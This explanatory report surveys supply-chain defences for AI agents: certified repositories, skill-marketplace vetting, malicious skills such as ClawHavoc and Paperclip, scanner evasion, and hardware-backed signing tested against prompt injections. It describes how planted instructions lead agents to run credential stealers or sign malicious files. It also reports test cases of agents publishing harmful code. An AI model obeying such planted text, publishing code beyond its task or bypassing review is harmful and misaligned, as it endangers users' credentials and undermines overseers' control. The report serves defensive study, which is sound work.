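An unknown library typically gets the verdict FETCH_ONLY, which means its files may be downloaded but nothing in them may run on the protected server. Later verdicts can widen the permission in steps. UNPACK_ONLY lets a tool open the archive and inspect it. BUILD_NO_NETWORK permits a build without general network access, and TEST_NO_SECRETS permits tests in an isolated environment that holds no sensitive data. RUN_DEV allows pdf-totals on a protected developer machine, and RUN_CI allows it on the servers that build and test software automatically. BLOCKED, the seventh verdict, rejects the library. Many packages run their own code during a build or installation, so a simple choice between "install" and "don't install" would come too late.

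Some of the evidence comes from a sandbox called Mirage Lab, which Taylor and colleagues warn can miss code that waits before acting or detects a test environment. They also state that ZitPit does not prove unknown software benign or make a compromised trusted publisher harmless. ZitPit ensures that a decision comes before execution, but the company still has to write a good policy for making that decision.

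### What exists so far

Enyedi reports no prototype or tests. As evidence that a large organisation can maintain such standards, he points to Azure Verified Modules, Microsoft's curated collection of templates for cloud infrastructure, though it covers a much narrower field.

Taylor and colleagues have built part of their system and sort its coverage into three groups:

- **Implemented:** the interception of Git requests, the blocking of selected dangerous commands in supervised sessions, and the blocking of some sensitive uploads.
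- **Partial:** control over code that runs while a Rust program is being built, and a rule that automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site, must refer to exact versions.
- **Planned:** npm, PyPI and downloaded installers, along with the configuration files that can change a tool's behaviour as soon as someone opens a project.

The invoice agent's most likely request falls in the planned group, because a Python script would normally get its library from PyPI. ZitPit could handle pdf-totals only because the example puts it in a Git repository.

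The one timing test covered five public repositories, with five requests per repository in each of three modes. The median time for a direct request to the public site was between 433 and 1,062 milliseconds, depending on the repository. It was 32 to 44 milliseconds for an approved copy on ZitPit's disk and 13 to 16 for one already in memory. These requests were only for lists of available versions, not for the code itself. In this test, ZitPit added no noticeable delay to that step for approved software. Taylor and colleagues give no figures for how long an unknown library waits or how many malicious packages the system would stop.

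### Where each design would stop a bad dependency

Under Enyedi's design, the agent would not find pdf-totals in the catalogue, so the request would end before any download. Someone would have to submit the library for certification, and the agent would have to work without it until it was certified. Under ZitPit, the files would arrive but stay in quarantine. If the library contained obviously malicious code, Enyedi's auditors should find it in the second stage, and ZitPit should block it after inspection. If the malicious code activated only on a certain date, both sandboxes could miss it, but Enyedi's design would have the advantage that a person also reads the sensitive code.

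The agent might also have invented the package name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and publish malware under it. Neither design would let that package run straight away, because the catalogue would not list it and ZitPit would treat it as unknown.

A compromised publisher is harder to deal with. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026, when malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, were published on npm from a compromised account. They installed a program that gave outsiders remote access. Enyedi's reviewers would have had to examine each new version before certifying it, and an added dependency would have changed the hash in the record. ZitPit would also treat the release as unknown,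 once it covers npm. But a company that automatically admitted everything from established publishers would have let the malicious versions through.

Code can also change after approval without any change to the approved files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts a demonstration in which a script passed review and later ran malicious code, because it named a dependency without fixing the version. Enyedi's hash of all dependencies should prevent this if the build system enforces it. ZitPit should catch the new version, but only if the script's later request for it also passes through ZitPit.

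### Reviewers' time

The plugin directory of WordPress, the website software, gives some idea of how much work human review takes, since a team of people checks new plugins before they are listed. WordPress' *A Year in the Plugins Team* (2026) reports that submissions rose from an average of 150 a week in 2024 to about 330 at the end of 2025. The weekly figures of 4 May 2026, in WordPress' *Plugins Team* (2026), show 546 requests, 385 approvals and 209 rejections. The queue held 4,770 plugins, of which 3,750 were waiting for their authors and about 1,000 for the team. In June, WordPress' *Update on the status of the team* (2026) credited the team's new reviewers with keeping the queue stable.

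Human reviewers can therefore keep up with several hundred submissions a week when they review as thoroughly as WordPress does. Enyedi's four stages would surely take longer. If an auditor needed one working day per module, 546 submissions a week would require about 110 full-time auditors, not counting updates to modules already certified.

AI systems can do some of the searching for flaws. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI agents audited 16 widely used packages for the programming language Rust and found 284 faults, at a median cost of $44 per audit. The researchers reviewed and reported 83 of these, and by publication maintainers had fixed 26 and rejected none. A repository could easily afford such audits, but people would still have to read the results and repair the code. WordPress has also added an AI reviewer and now holds automatic updates for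 a day, according to HostingAdvice's *WordPress Adds AI Plugin Reviews, Slowing Auto-Updates by 24 Hours*.

### Security updates that arrive late

Delaying an update by a day does little harm if the update changes the colour of a button, but more if it closes a hole that attackers are already using. Yet a delay can also protect users, as the axios case shows. Since July 2025, GitHub's update tool Dependabot has offered a "cooldown", which postpones adopting new releases so that others have time to find malware in them. This depends on somebody examining the release during the delay. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted the cooldown. Of the general delays these projects kept, 64.3% were set to seven days.

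Sharma and colleagues instead favour installing the latest release. They cite an earlier finding that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues, and they show that agents make the problem worse by recalling old version numbers from their training data. In programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With YUL's hook installed, the agents switched to the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs in which they had first chosen an old one. However, a hook that always requires the latest release would have steered agents towards the malicious axios versions while one of them was the newest.

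A certified catalogue would spare the agent from relying on its memory, but it would always lag behind the public registry. Enyedi's rule that a module can be certified only if its own dependencies are patched and verified makes this lag harder to manage. When a flaw in a common library becomes public, the old version stops being acceptable before the new one is certified. The patch also changes the dependency hash of every module that uses the library, directly or indirectly, which could affect tens of thousands of records for a library like XZ. A computer can recalculate the hashes quickly, but Enyedi does not specify whether the modules would need a fresh review. A repository would probably need a faster procedure for security fixes, in which auditors read only the changed lines. This would give attackers a reason to disguise malware as an urgent fix.

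### Going round the repository

Taylor and colleagues measured speed because, they argue, developers routinely bypass mandatory controls that are slower than the public network. But their test covered only approved software. A developer with a deadline and a library in quarantine has a much stronger reason to bypass the controls, for example by downloading the library in a browser or copying it from a colleague. ZitPit's guarantee fails for any path that it does not intercept. Companies usually also need an emergency override, which becomes the normal route if staff use it every week. A firewall that lets build servers connect only to the approved store would close many of these paths, but work would then stop whenever the store failed.

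An agent can also write the missing library itself, and it may do so without intending to evade a rule. In 34 of 180 runs without the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 finished the task without declaring the expected dependency. If a strict catalogue makes this more common, companies could end up replacing widely used public code with new code that nobody has reviewed. Enyedi cites a test led by Carnegie Mellon University in which leading coding agents produced working solutions for about 61% of tasks, but only 10.5% of the results were also secure. He recommends programming languages with strict compilers for the code that joins certified modules together. Such compilers catch many structural errors, but they don't catch mistakes such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

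Agents can also mistake the check for an attack. In 11 runs, DeepSeek identified YUL's message as a possible prompt injection because the recommended versions were newer than its training data, and in two of those runs it did not end on the recommended release. This was a reasonable response, since the message appeared in a tool's output with no indication of who had sent it. Claude Code, the other runtime in the test, labels such messages as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat them as the user's own. Opus then followed the same advice without objection.

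### Certified parts in an unsafe whole

Suppose the catalogue contains one module that reads files and another that sends text to a web address. Reviewers correctly certified both, because neither can leak a confidential invoice alone. An agent that has both can read the invoice and send it to an outside address. The interface contracts that Enyedi relies on for safe assembly would not prevent this, because the first module returns text and the second accepts it.

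Let F = {read files, send data} be the forbidden combination of capabilities, and let two modules have the capabilities A = {read files} and B = {send data}. Neither A nor B contains all of F, but their union does. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general result that two components can together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone.

It is harder to establish how often this happens in practice. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public skill marketplace, and kept the 651 whose own capabilities matched none of ten forbidden combinations. In 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, the two skills' capabilities together matched at least one forbidden combination. The software that assigned the capabilities was deliberately over-inclusive, so people checked a sample of 200 matches. From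 this, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 18% of the matches were real risks, which would be roughly 4% of all pairs.

A risky pair of skills does not necessarily lead to harm. Wang and colleagues asked several models to download and run a program using the skills they had. Claude Haiku 4.5 began doing so in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest with none installed. In that experiment, the choice of model mattered more than which pair of skills was installed.

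*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection across skills, in which an agent reads planted text with one skill and acts on it with another. It found 612 insecure chains among 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's review. Attacks through these chains succeeded in 79.2% of attempts on average across nine combinations of agent software and model. The review relied on the assumption that one skill's output would be harmless as another's input. However, only 13.7% of the chains consisted entirely of skills that a separate scanner also rated safe, so stricter review of individual skills might have prevented many of the others.

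An agent can also come to trust one component because another endorses it. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), endorsements passed from skill to skill led most of the models to install a harmful skill more than 83% of the time. A certified module that recommends an uncertified one could similarly lead a model to install it, unless something other than the model blocks modules outside the catalogue.

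People cannot certify every combination of skills in advance. The 651 skills in Wang and colleagues' sample form more than 45 million groups of three. But an agent with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, and their checker examines a newly installed set in less than a millisecond. Enyedi's records list the permissions each module needs, so a build tool could add them up before it accepts another module. Such a tool would raise many false alarms, judging by the share of matches that human reviewers rejected.

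The invoice agent would trigger one immediately, because it has to read invoices and send payment instructions. Forbidding that combination would make the agent useless. Egress control is more practical for an agent like this, because it applies whichever module sends the data. ZitPit's check on outgoing data provides some of this control by blocking certain sensitive uploads, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover programs that open their own network connections.

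## Public marketplaces for agent skills

The company with the invoice agent could write the agent's skill itself or download one from a public marketplace in seconds. Anthropic announced the skill format on 16 October 2025, and according to Cano Gabarda's *Agent Skills* (2026), many other agents now support it. Within months one marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills, most of which *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes as unvetted community contributions. Enyedi's certified repository would admit a module only after people had read its sensitive code, whereas the large skill marketplaces rely mainly on automated scanners.

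### What a skill contains and what it may do

A skill is an ordinary folder of files. Its main file, SKILL.md, holds a description and the instructions. The folder for an invoice skill might also contain a list of account codes and a script that extracts totals.

An agent loads a skill in stages. Zavodchik, a security researcher at Akamai, explains that the agent first loads only the description of each skill, which saves space in the text the model can handle at once. When an invoice arrives and a skill's description fits the task, the agent loads that skill's instructions. These may refer to other files in the folder, which the agent opens only if it needs them. An agent may therefore first read part of a skill weeks after someone installed it.

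A skill's instructions and scripts run with whatever access the agent already has, whereas a phone app usually has to ask before it uses the camera or contact list. According to Ji and colleagues, the agent's access can include local files, stored passwords, terminals and outside services. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that installing a malicious skill hands over complete control of the agent's identity. If the invoice agent installed a skill meant only to reformat dates, that skill could also schedule payments.

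### How ClawHub and skills.sh vet skills

ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Anyone can publish on it. In an earlier announcement, OpenClaw introduced scans of all skills by VirusTotal, a service that recognises known malware. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now describes a three-part audit. A scanner called SkillSpector and another from the Chinese company Tencent look for dangerous patterns. ClawHub's system, ClawScan, then reviews their findings together with the skill's instructions, files and declared permissions.

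ClawScan mainly assesses whether a skill's contents fit its name and description. A skill may ask for a password if its purpose requires one and the publisher discloses this. The audit produces a status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) and a separate risk level, which reflects how much power the skill has when used as intended. In OpenClaw's example, an honest skill that publishes content gets Review with medium risk because it acts through the user's account. An honest invoice skill would probably get Review or Warn because it handles money, and the user would have to read the findings and decide.

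ClawHub also rejects any skill that contains compiled Python, because its Tencent scanner cannot inspect those files. The ban will last until Tencent supplies a fix. Cohen's proof does not rule out rejecting files that a scanner cannot inspect.

After publication, users can report a skill, and staff can hide or remove it. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* also describes daily checks for signs of abuse by publishers, which can lead to a warning and then automatic action against the account. If the scanners block a version, its publisher can download the scan results, correct the skill and resubmit it. Honest publishers need this process, but it also gives attackers useful feedback.

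The other large marketplace, skills.sh, belongs to the cloud company Vercel. It is a directory of skills that stay in their authors' GitHub repositories. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* names the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk as outside auditors. The site hides skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search results, and the installation tool shows the audit results before adding a skill.

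In May 2026, skills.sh excluded a skill from its directory only if it failed every partner's audit, which is a lenient rule. If three auditors each caught 90% of malicious skills and their mistakes were independent, all three would catch only about 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the other 27% would stay in the directory. At a 70% detection rate, about 66% would stay. Many of these would carry a warning, which helps a careful person more than an agent that installs skills by itself.

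skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs anyone who finds a problem with a skill to its author, through the skill's GitHub page. That makes sense for an ordinary fault but is useless if the author is the attacker. skills.sh's *Documentation* gives a separate Vercel address for security issues. Both marketplaces state that their audits guarantee nothing, and neither describes a person reading every skill before publication, as the WordPress team does with plugins.

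### Skills that were malicious from the start

In February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported that 341 were malicious (Koi, 2026). Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills had names that suggested popular uses, such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking cryptocurrency wallets. Their documentation told users to first install another program, which was malware. On Apple computers, it was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and rents for $500 to $1,000 a month. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. Some of the new malicious ones posed as security scanners.

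About 12% of the skills in Koi's first count were malicious, and about 8% in its second. Unit 42 cites a report by the antivirus company Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed only 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The rates probably differ because the researchers looked in different places and required different amounts of proof. A single attacker can also change the rate considerably. Without ClawHavoc, Koi's first count would have included only six malicious skills.

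The rate matters because it largely determines how useful a scanner's warnings are. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested several scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
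| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

In Koi's first count, 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. A scanner as accurate as Sentry's would catch about 336 of them and wrongly flag about 590 of the other 2,516. Staff could review those 926 warnings in a few weeks. Among 98,380 skills with only 157 malicious ones, the same scanner would catch about 154 and raise some 23,000 false alarms. That is roughly 150 false alarms for each real find, and few people would keep reading such warnings for long. A marketplace can avoid this problem with a scanner like VirusTotal, but in this test VirusTotal missed nearly four in five malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* attributes the misses to the fact that the harmful step is often a believable request in plain language, which leaves nothing for a malware signature to match.

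### A skill that passed review and changed its effect

On 22 June 2026, AIR, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published an account of an experiment with a skill it had built for designing web pages. The skill relied on a real design tool from Google but referred agents to a website owned by AIR for the tool's documentation.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scanners, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, found no malicious code in the skill because it contained none. AIR put the skill on a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. After the skill had passed its checks, AIR changed the content of the outside website. Agents that used the skill then followed the new instructions there with the access their users had given them. AIR's instructions were harmless and collected only the user's email address, but a criminal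 could have asked for much more.

AIR, which benefits commercially if the problem looks large, claims that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The basic mechanism is better supported. The software trainer Johannes Hoppe examined the skill and the record of its review on GitHub, where the file was still available three months later. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), he confirms that the reviewed file held no malicious code. He also observes that an honest author would write almost the same instructions for a new tool whose documentation changes often, so the only thing wrong with the skill was the address.

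Security engineers call this kind of gap a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The reviewers checked a file whose instructions were all acceptable, but the agent later acted on the file and a website together. The review rested on the assumption that everything that would guide the agent was already in the folder.

A stricter marketplace could reject skills that take instructions from outside pages, but it would exclude many legitimate ones. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that drew instructions from unverified outside sources, with 6.7 million installations in total. A marketplace could instead save a copy of each outside page at review and have agents read the copy. Agents would then sometimes work from outdated documentation, a drawback much like that of delayed updates in a certified repository.

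### The Paperclip skills

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a July 2026 attack that used a similar gap, but this time the attacker changed the skill files themselves. On 2 July, somebody copied the public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published the copy under a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, still identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run credential-stealing software. It searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys, including the tokens that developers use to publish packages.

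The skills kept their names, pages and install counts after the change. On 11 July they were among that day's most popular, and the highest ranked eighth. By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. The number of people affected is unknown and probably much smaller, because someone who installed six of the skills would count six times. The total also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were clean, and an agent that installed a malicious version may never have reached the harmful instructions.

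The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity reported them. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, then removed them within 12 hours. PyPI is an older registry that many security researchers watch, which may explain part of this difference. The packages also contained malware from their first release, whereas a check of the skills when they first appeared would have found nothing wrong.

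The removal did not delete the skills from machines that already had them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that users must delete those copies by hand.

### Scanners against disguised skills

Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested how well scanners detect malicious skills when an attacker tries to evade them. They took 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub and altered their form in two ways while keeping the malicious behaviour. They then ran six scanners on the full set and two others, which depend on language models and cost more to run, on a random sample of 100.

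One kind of alteration got at least 90% of the skills past every scanner. The other got more than 80% past most scanners that rely on fixed rules, and 96% past a Cisco scanner that combines rules with a language model. Vigile, the rule-based scanner least affected by this second kind, missed about 68%. These percentages cover only skills that the scanner had flagged before they were altered. In a separate test of 87 tasks, agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well with altered skills as with the originals.

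The scanners' developers had assumed that a dangerous skill would look dangerous in the files they chose to inspect. The test was hard on the scanners because they are open source and the researchers could study their rules. A marketplace with secret rules might do better, at least until attackers inferred enough of the rules from rejected submissions.

The researchers therefore built SkillDetonate, which instead evaluates a skill by its effects. A real agent runs the skill inside an isolated test computer. Whenever the skill opens a file that would normally hold a password or key, SkillDetonate supplies a labelled dummy value and tracks where the label goes. It raises an alarm if data with that label goes to an unapproved destination, or if the skill writes files or runs programs where it isn't permitted to.

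SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the attacks in a benchmark of artificial attacks, counting original and altered versions, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless skills. It caught 87.3% on average of 622 malicious skills that other researchers had collected from real marketplaces. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of those real skills in their original form but only 10.1% after one of the alterations.

The false-positive rate is the least certain of these results. The 2.0% rate comes from three false alarms among only 150 harmless examples, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Even at 2%, a marketplace with 98,000 harmless skills would get almost 2,000 false alarms. Computing time is less of an obstacle. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, so 60,000 skills would take about 2,550 hours, or roughly a day on 100 machines. The marketplace would have to repeat the test whenever a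 skill changed.

SkillDetonate missed most of the real attacks that it failed to detect because the test agent read the malicious instruction but did not act on it, so there was no harmful behaviour to observe. A different agent might have obeyed. Ji and colleagues also expect attackers to write skills that behave well when they detect a test. A runtime test before 22 June would probably have passed AIR's skill, since the outside website was harmless at the time of review.

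### What signatures and pinned hashes would have stopped

Pinning a hash means recording the hash of an approved version and refusing any other. This would have helped most with the Paperclip skills. If a company had installed them on 5 July and pinned the hash of the whole folder, its agents would have refused the new version after the change on 11 July, because the hash would no longer have matched. Pinning would not have protected a company that first installed the skills on 12 July, because it would have pinned the malicious version.

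The marketplace could also protect that second company by pinning the versions its auditors had examined. The installation tool would then refuse the changed skills until they passed a new audit. Ji and colleagues recommend a similar check for individual machines, which would record a skill's hash when the scanner runs and check it again before each use. They warn that this would break skills that update themselves. It would also stop only one of the two kinds of alteration they describe, because a skill altered before submission has the same hash at the scan and at every later use.

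A signature from the publisher would have protected users less. The attacker controlled the copied Paperclip repository from the first day and could have signed both the clean and the malicious versions with the same key. Only a user who knew to expect the real Paperclip project's signature would have noticed that it was missing. The same is true of the 29 ClawHavoc skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own tool.

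Signatures and pinned hashes on the skills would not have stopped the rest of ClawHavoc. The skills were malicious when they arrived, so the signatures would have verified and the hashes would have matched. An allow-list on the user's computer would have been more likely to work. Koi found that the malware for Apple computers was not signed with an Apple developer certificate, so a machine that strictly required one should have blocked it.

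AIR's experiment is the clearest case of both mechanisms failing. The skill's file was the same at review, installation and use, so its hash would have matched and any signature would have been valid each time.

Pinning can also make recovery harder. If the company had pinned a malicious version of the Paperclip skills, that version would still have matched the pin after Vercel removed the skills, unless the company's machines also made the status check that M M proposes.

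Egress control would have limited the damage in most of these cases, even when reviewers missed the problem. The invoice agent's firewall, which allows only the payment system and the supplier database, would have blocked connections to both AIR's website and the address where the Paperclip malware sent stolen passwords. It would not stop a malicious skill that used the payment system itself.

### Repositories as a way out

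A firewall like this usually has to allow access to the store where the agent gets its skills and libraries. If the store is a public registry, the agent may be able to upload through the same connection. The vetting described so far protects people who download code, but does little to stop an agent from publishing code it wrote itself or copied from the company.

Two events from 2026 show that this can happen during tests. An Anthropic model published a package in a misconfigured test, and the package ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in July (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a human maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code, Business Standard reported in August (*UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*).

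Two events are too few to show how often agents would do this in ordinary use or how often a maintainer would notice, but they suggest that the type of repository matters. In a project with a maintainer, a person must accept each contribution, while an open registry or marketplace may offer new code to strangers before anyone has read it. On a skill marketplace, the next reader could also be another agent. Koi's report is written in the voice of an OpenClaw bot that regularly downloads new skills for itself. Code could pass from one such agent to another without a person seeing it.

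Signing would not prevent this either. If the invoice agent published a skill from the company's account, the signature would correctly identify the company as the publisher, and users who trusted the company would install the skill. A marketplace can suspend the account afterwards, but other machines may already have copies by then.

The invoice agent needs to download skills but has no reason to publish any, so the company could have it fetch them from an internal copy of the marketplace that accepts no uploads from agents. The company should also keep publishing tokens off the agent's machine. Anyone who holds such a token can release software in its owner's name, which is why the Paperclip malware searched for them, and an agent with access to the same files could find them too. A software company whose agents prepare releases every day cannot ban publishing altogether. A person could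 hold the token and approve each release, but would have the same trouble keeping up as any other reviewer.

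## Agents that can request a code signature

A company could clear its backlog of unreviewed scripts by letting the invoice agent request signatures for them. The server's allow-list would then accept each script as soon as it was signed. Agents that prepare software releases could also request signatures this way. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a prototype that lets an agent request signatures but places a series of checks between the agent and the signing key.

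### Why hardware storage is not enough

According to Sambrook and Sovio, most agents keep their signing keys in ordinary files, environment variables or memory. Any tool the agent calls can read these with the agent's permissions, so an instruction planted in an e-mail can be enough to make the agent give the key away. A hardware keystore, which is a chip, smart card or separate device, prevents this by generating the key internally and returning only finished signatures. The agent refers to the key by a number that is useless outside the current session.

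The agent can still request signatures. If planted text leads it to submit a malicious file, the keystore signs the file because the request comes through a valid session. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The key-safes in the 2021 proposal had the same limitation.

Storing the key in hardware still improves security, because an attacker who misleads an agent gets only the signatures that the agent can request while it is running. A thief with a copied key could sign anything, anywhere, until others stop accepting the key. However, a single signature on a malicious release may be enough for the attacker.

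### The checks in front of the key

In the prototype, a program called the Agent Kernel receives every request before the keystore does. The operator first registers the agent with a manifest, which lists the tools the agent may use and the kinds of input it may give them, and which the agent cannot change. At the start of each conversation, the kernel issues an encrypted token that contains the agent's identity, its permitted actions, a signing quota, an expiry time and the user's exact request. The kernel does this before the agent reads any outside material, so that material cannot alter the recorded request.

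When the agent asks for a signature, the kernel makes several checks that don't involve a language model:

- The requested action must be within the scope of the manifest.
- The agent must have some of its quota left. In the tests, this was 15 signatures in a session of 300 seconds.
- The request must be new. Each one carries a number that the kernel accepts only once, so nobody can record an approved request and replay it.
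- If the operator registered a document's hash in advance, the hash of the submitted document must match it.
- If the agent has fetched a web page during the session, a person must approve the signature.

The operator registers the hash through a command that is not among the agent's tools. The kernel holds one hash at a time, so approving a new document cancels the previous approval.

A small language model then checks whether the request fits what the user asked for. It receives the name of the tool, the key, the file's name and size, and the beginning of the file's hash. It does not receive the file's contents, because text in the file could mislead the model as easily as it could mislead the agent.

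Sambrook and Sovio illustrate the checks with a coding agent that has to commit a bug fix, which means recording it in the project's history. In Variant A, the agent finds the bug and writes the fix itself. In Variant B, the operator has already approved an exact patch, and the agent only applies it. Suppose that in both cases the agent reads a file with a planted instruction to sign different code:

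| | Variant A: the agent writes the patch | Variant B: the operator approved the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | The patch does not exist yet, so the operator has no hash to register | The operator registers the patch's hash |
| The agent submits the wrong code | The kernel has nothing to compare it with and passes the request on | The hashes differ, so the kernel refuses within a millisecond |
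| The judge's part | It is the only automatic check on the choice of file | It checks only requests whose hash matched |
| A person's part | Someone must approve, or the request expires | Usually none |

The hash prevents any substitution in Variant B, but it cannot correct a mistake the operator made when reviewing the patch. Variant A is harder, and it is the normal case for an agent meant to save people work. If the agent put a malicious line into a correctly named file, the judge could not detect it, so the person who approves the request would have to read the code.

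All of the invoice agent's scripts fall under Variant A, so the company would still need someone to review each one. As a partial solution, Sambrook and Sovio suggest committing to an action's effect in advance, for example by fixing a payment's amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. The company could take both from the purchase order, and the kernel could then refuse a payment to any other account, whatever the agent's script had calculated. This would work only for invoices with a purchase order, but those are probably the majority in many companies.

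### What the tests found

The main test used attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt injections. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) each went through 48 trials with the checks and 48 without. The attacks succeeded in 26 of the 144 trials without the checks (18.1%) and in none of the 144 with them.

In 108 of the unprotected trials, the keystore held the key and only the kernel's checks were off. The models still signed a document the user had not asked for in 18 of these trials, which confirms that hardware storage does not block signing requests from a misled model. In the other 36 unprotected trials, the key was in an ordinary file, and the models disclosed it in 8.

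The operator had registered the correct hash before every protected trial, so any attempt to sign another document was bound to fail. The zero therefore shows that the prototype works as designed in Variant B, but it provides no evidence about Variant A. The 18.1% does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the models had instructions to do whatever users and tools told them. A fourth model, Minimax-M27, complied only once in 48 unprotected trials. Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the totals because its resistance would have hidden the effect of the checks.

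The models completed all 20 harmless tasks they attempted, so the checks did not block legitimate work. None of the 80 direct attacks on the session succeeded. These attacks tried to reuse an old key exchange, alter a token, replace the user's request or exceed the quota.

A further set of tests is more useful for judging Variant A. Here the attack was in the description of a tool, as it might be if someone had taken over the server that provides it. The table gives the share of trials in which gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in that order, signed the attacker's file:

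| Check in use | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash registered in advance | 100% / 88.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Approval by a person | 86.7% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Judge alone, file with an unrelated name | 90.0% / 90.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Judge alone, file with a plausible name | 76.7% / 73.3% | 80.0% / 66.7% |

The judge worked only when the attacker's file had a name unlike the expected one. When the name resembled a later version of the right document, the judge blocked no requests in 60 trials. Sambrook and Sovio report this result and do not rely on the judge for any guarantee. They keep it because it can spare people some obviously wrong requests.

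The guarantee in Variant A therefore depends on the person who approves requests, but the tests did not include one. In the attack trials, the requests expired without an answer, which the kernel treats as a refusal. In the harmless task that needed approval, the test software approved the request automatically. The results show that a request without a registered hash reaches the approval step, but not whether a busy employee would recognise a bad one. The prototype also does not limit how many requests it sends to an employee, and people who have to approve dozens a day tend to stop reading them.

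A signature took about 0.35 seconds on a real security chip, or 1.4 seconds with the judge, which is fast enough for releases. But when 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 requests failed, nearly all because the session expired while they waited. Companies also have to block other ways of using the key. Git can use a keystore directly, without going through the kernel, so Sambrook and Sovio advise giving people and agents separate keys.

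### Valid signatures on malicious software

Attackers obtained valid signatures on malicious software long before agents could request them. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had altered the build system at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, to add a backdoor to the company's updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The customers had relied on the build system to compile only what SolarWinds' developers had written. Neither a hardware keystore nor a registered hash computed from the altered build would have prevented this.

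Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025), by a former Microsoft manager who oversaw the signing system, describes how criminals abused Windows signing in 2025 by misusing two remote-support tools. They did not need to break in. ConnectWise's installer kept its settings, including the address of the controlling server, in an area that the signature did not cover. So attackers could point the program at their own server while the signature stayed valid. Windows treated the signature as covering everything that determined what the program would do. An AI agent with a signed runtime and unsigned instructions has the same weakness.

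The other company, Atera, gave anyone with an e-mail address a free trial and a customised installer, which it signed. Attackers passed these installers off as an app from River, a financial company. The failed assumption was that the publisher named in a signature controls how the software will be used. This case is the closest parallel to a misled agent because Atera's signing service was working normally when it fulfilled the attackers' requests. An industry rule from 2023 already required companies to keep signing keys in hardware, but according to Unmitigated Risk, the rule is irrelevant to this kind of abuse.

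Provenance records how a package was built, so it should help in cases like SolarWinds. But on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, all with valid provenance. This took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA (2026) explains that the attackers had got their own code into TanStack's official build, where it could reach the credential used for signing. The provenance correctly named the repository and build process, so a user who checked for the expected builder would have found nothing wrong.

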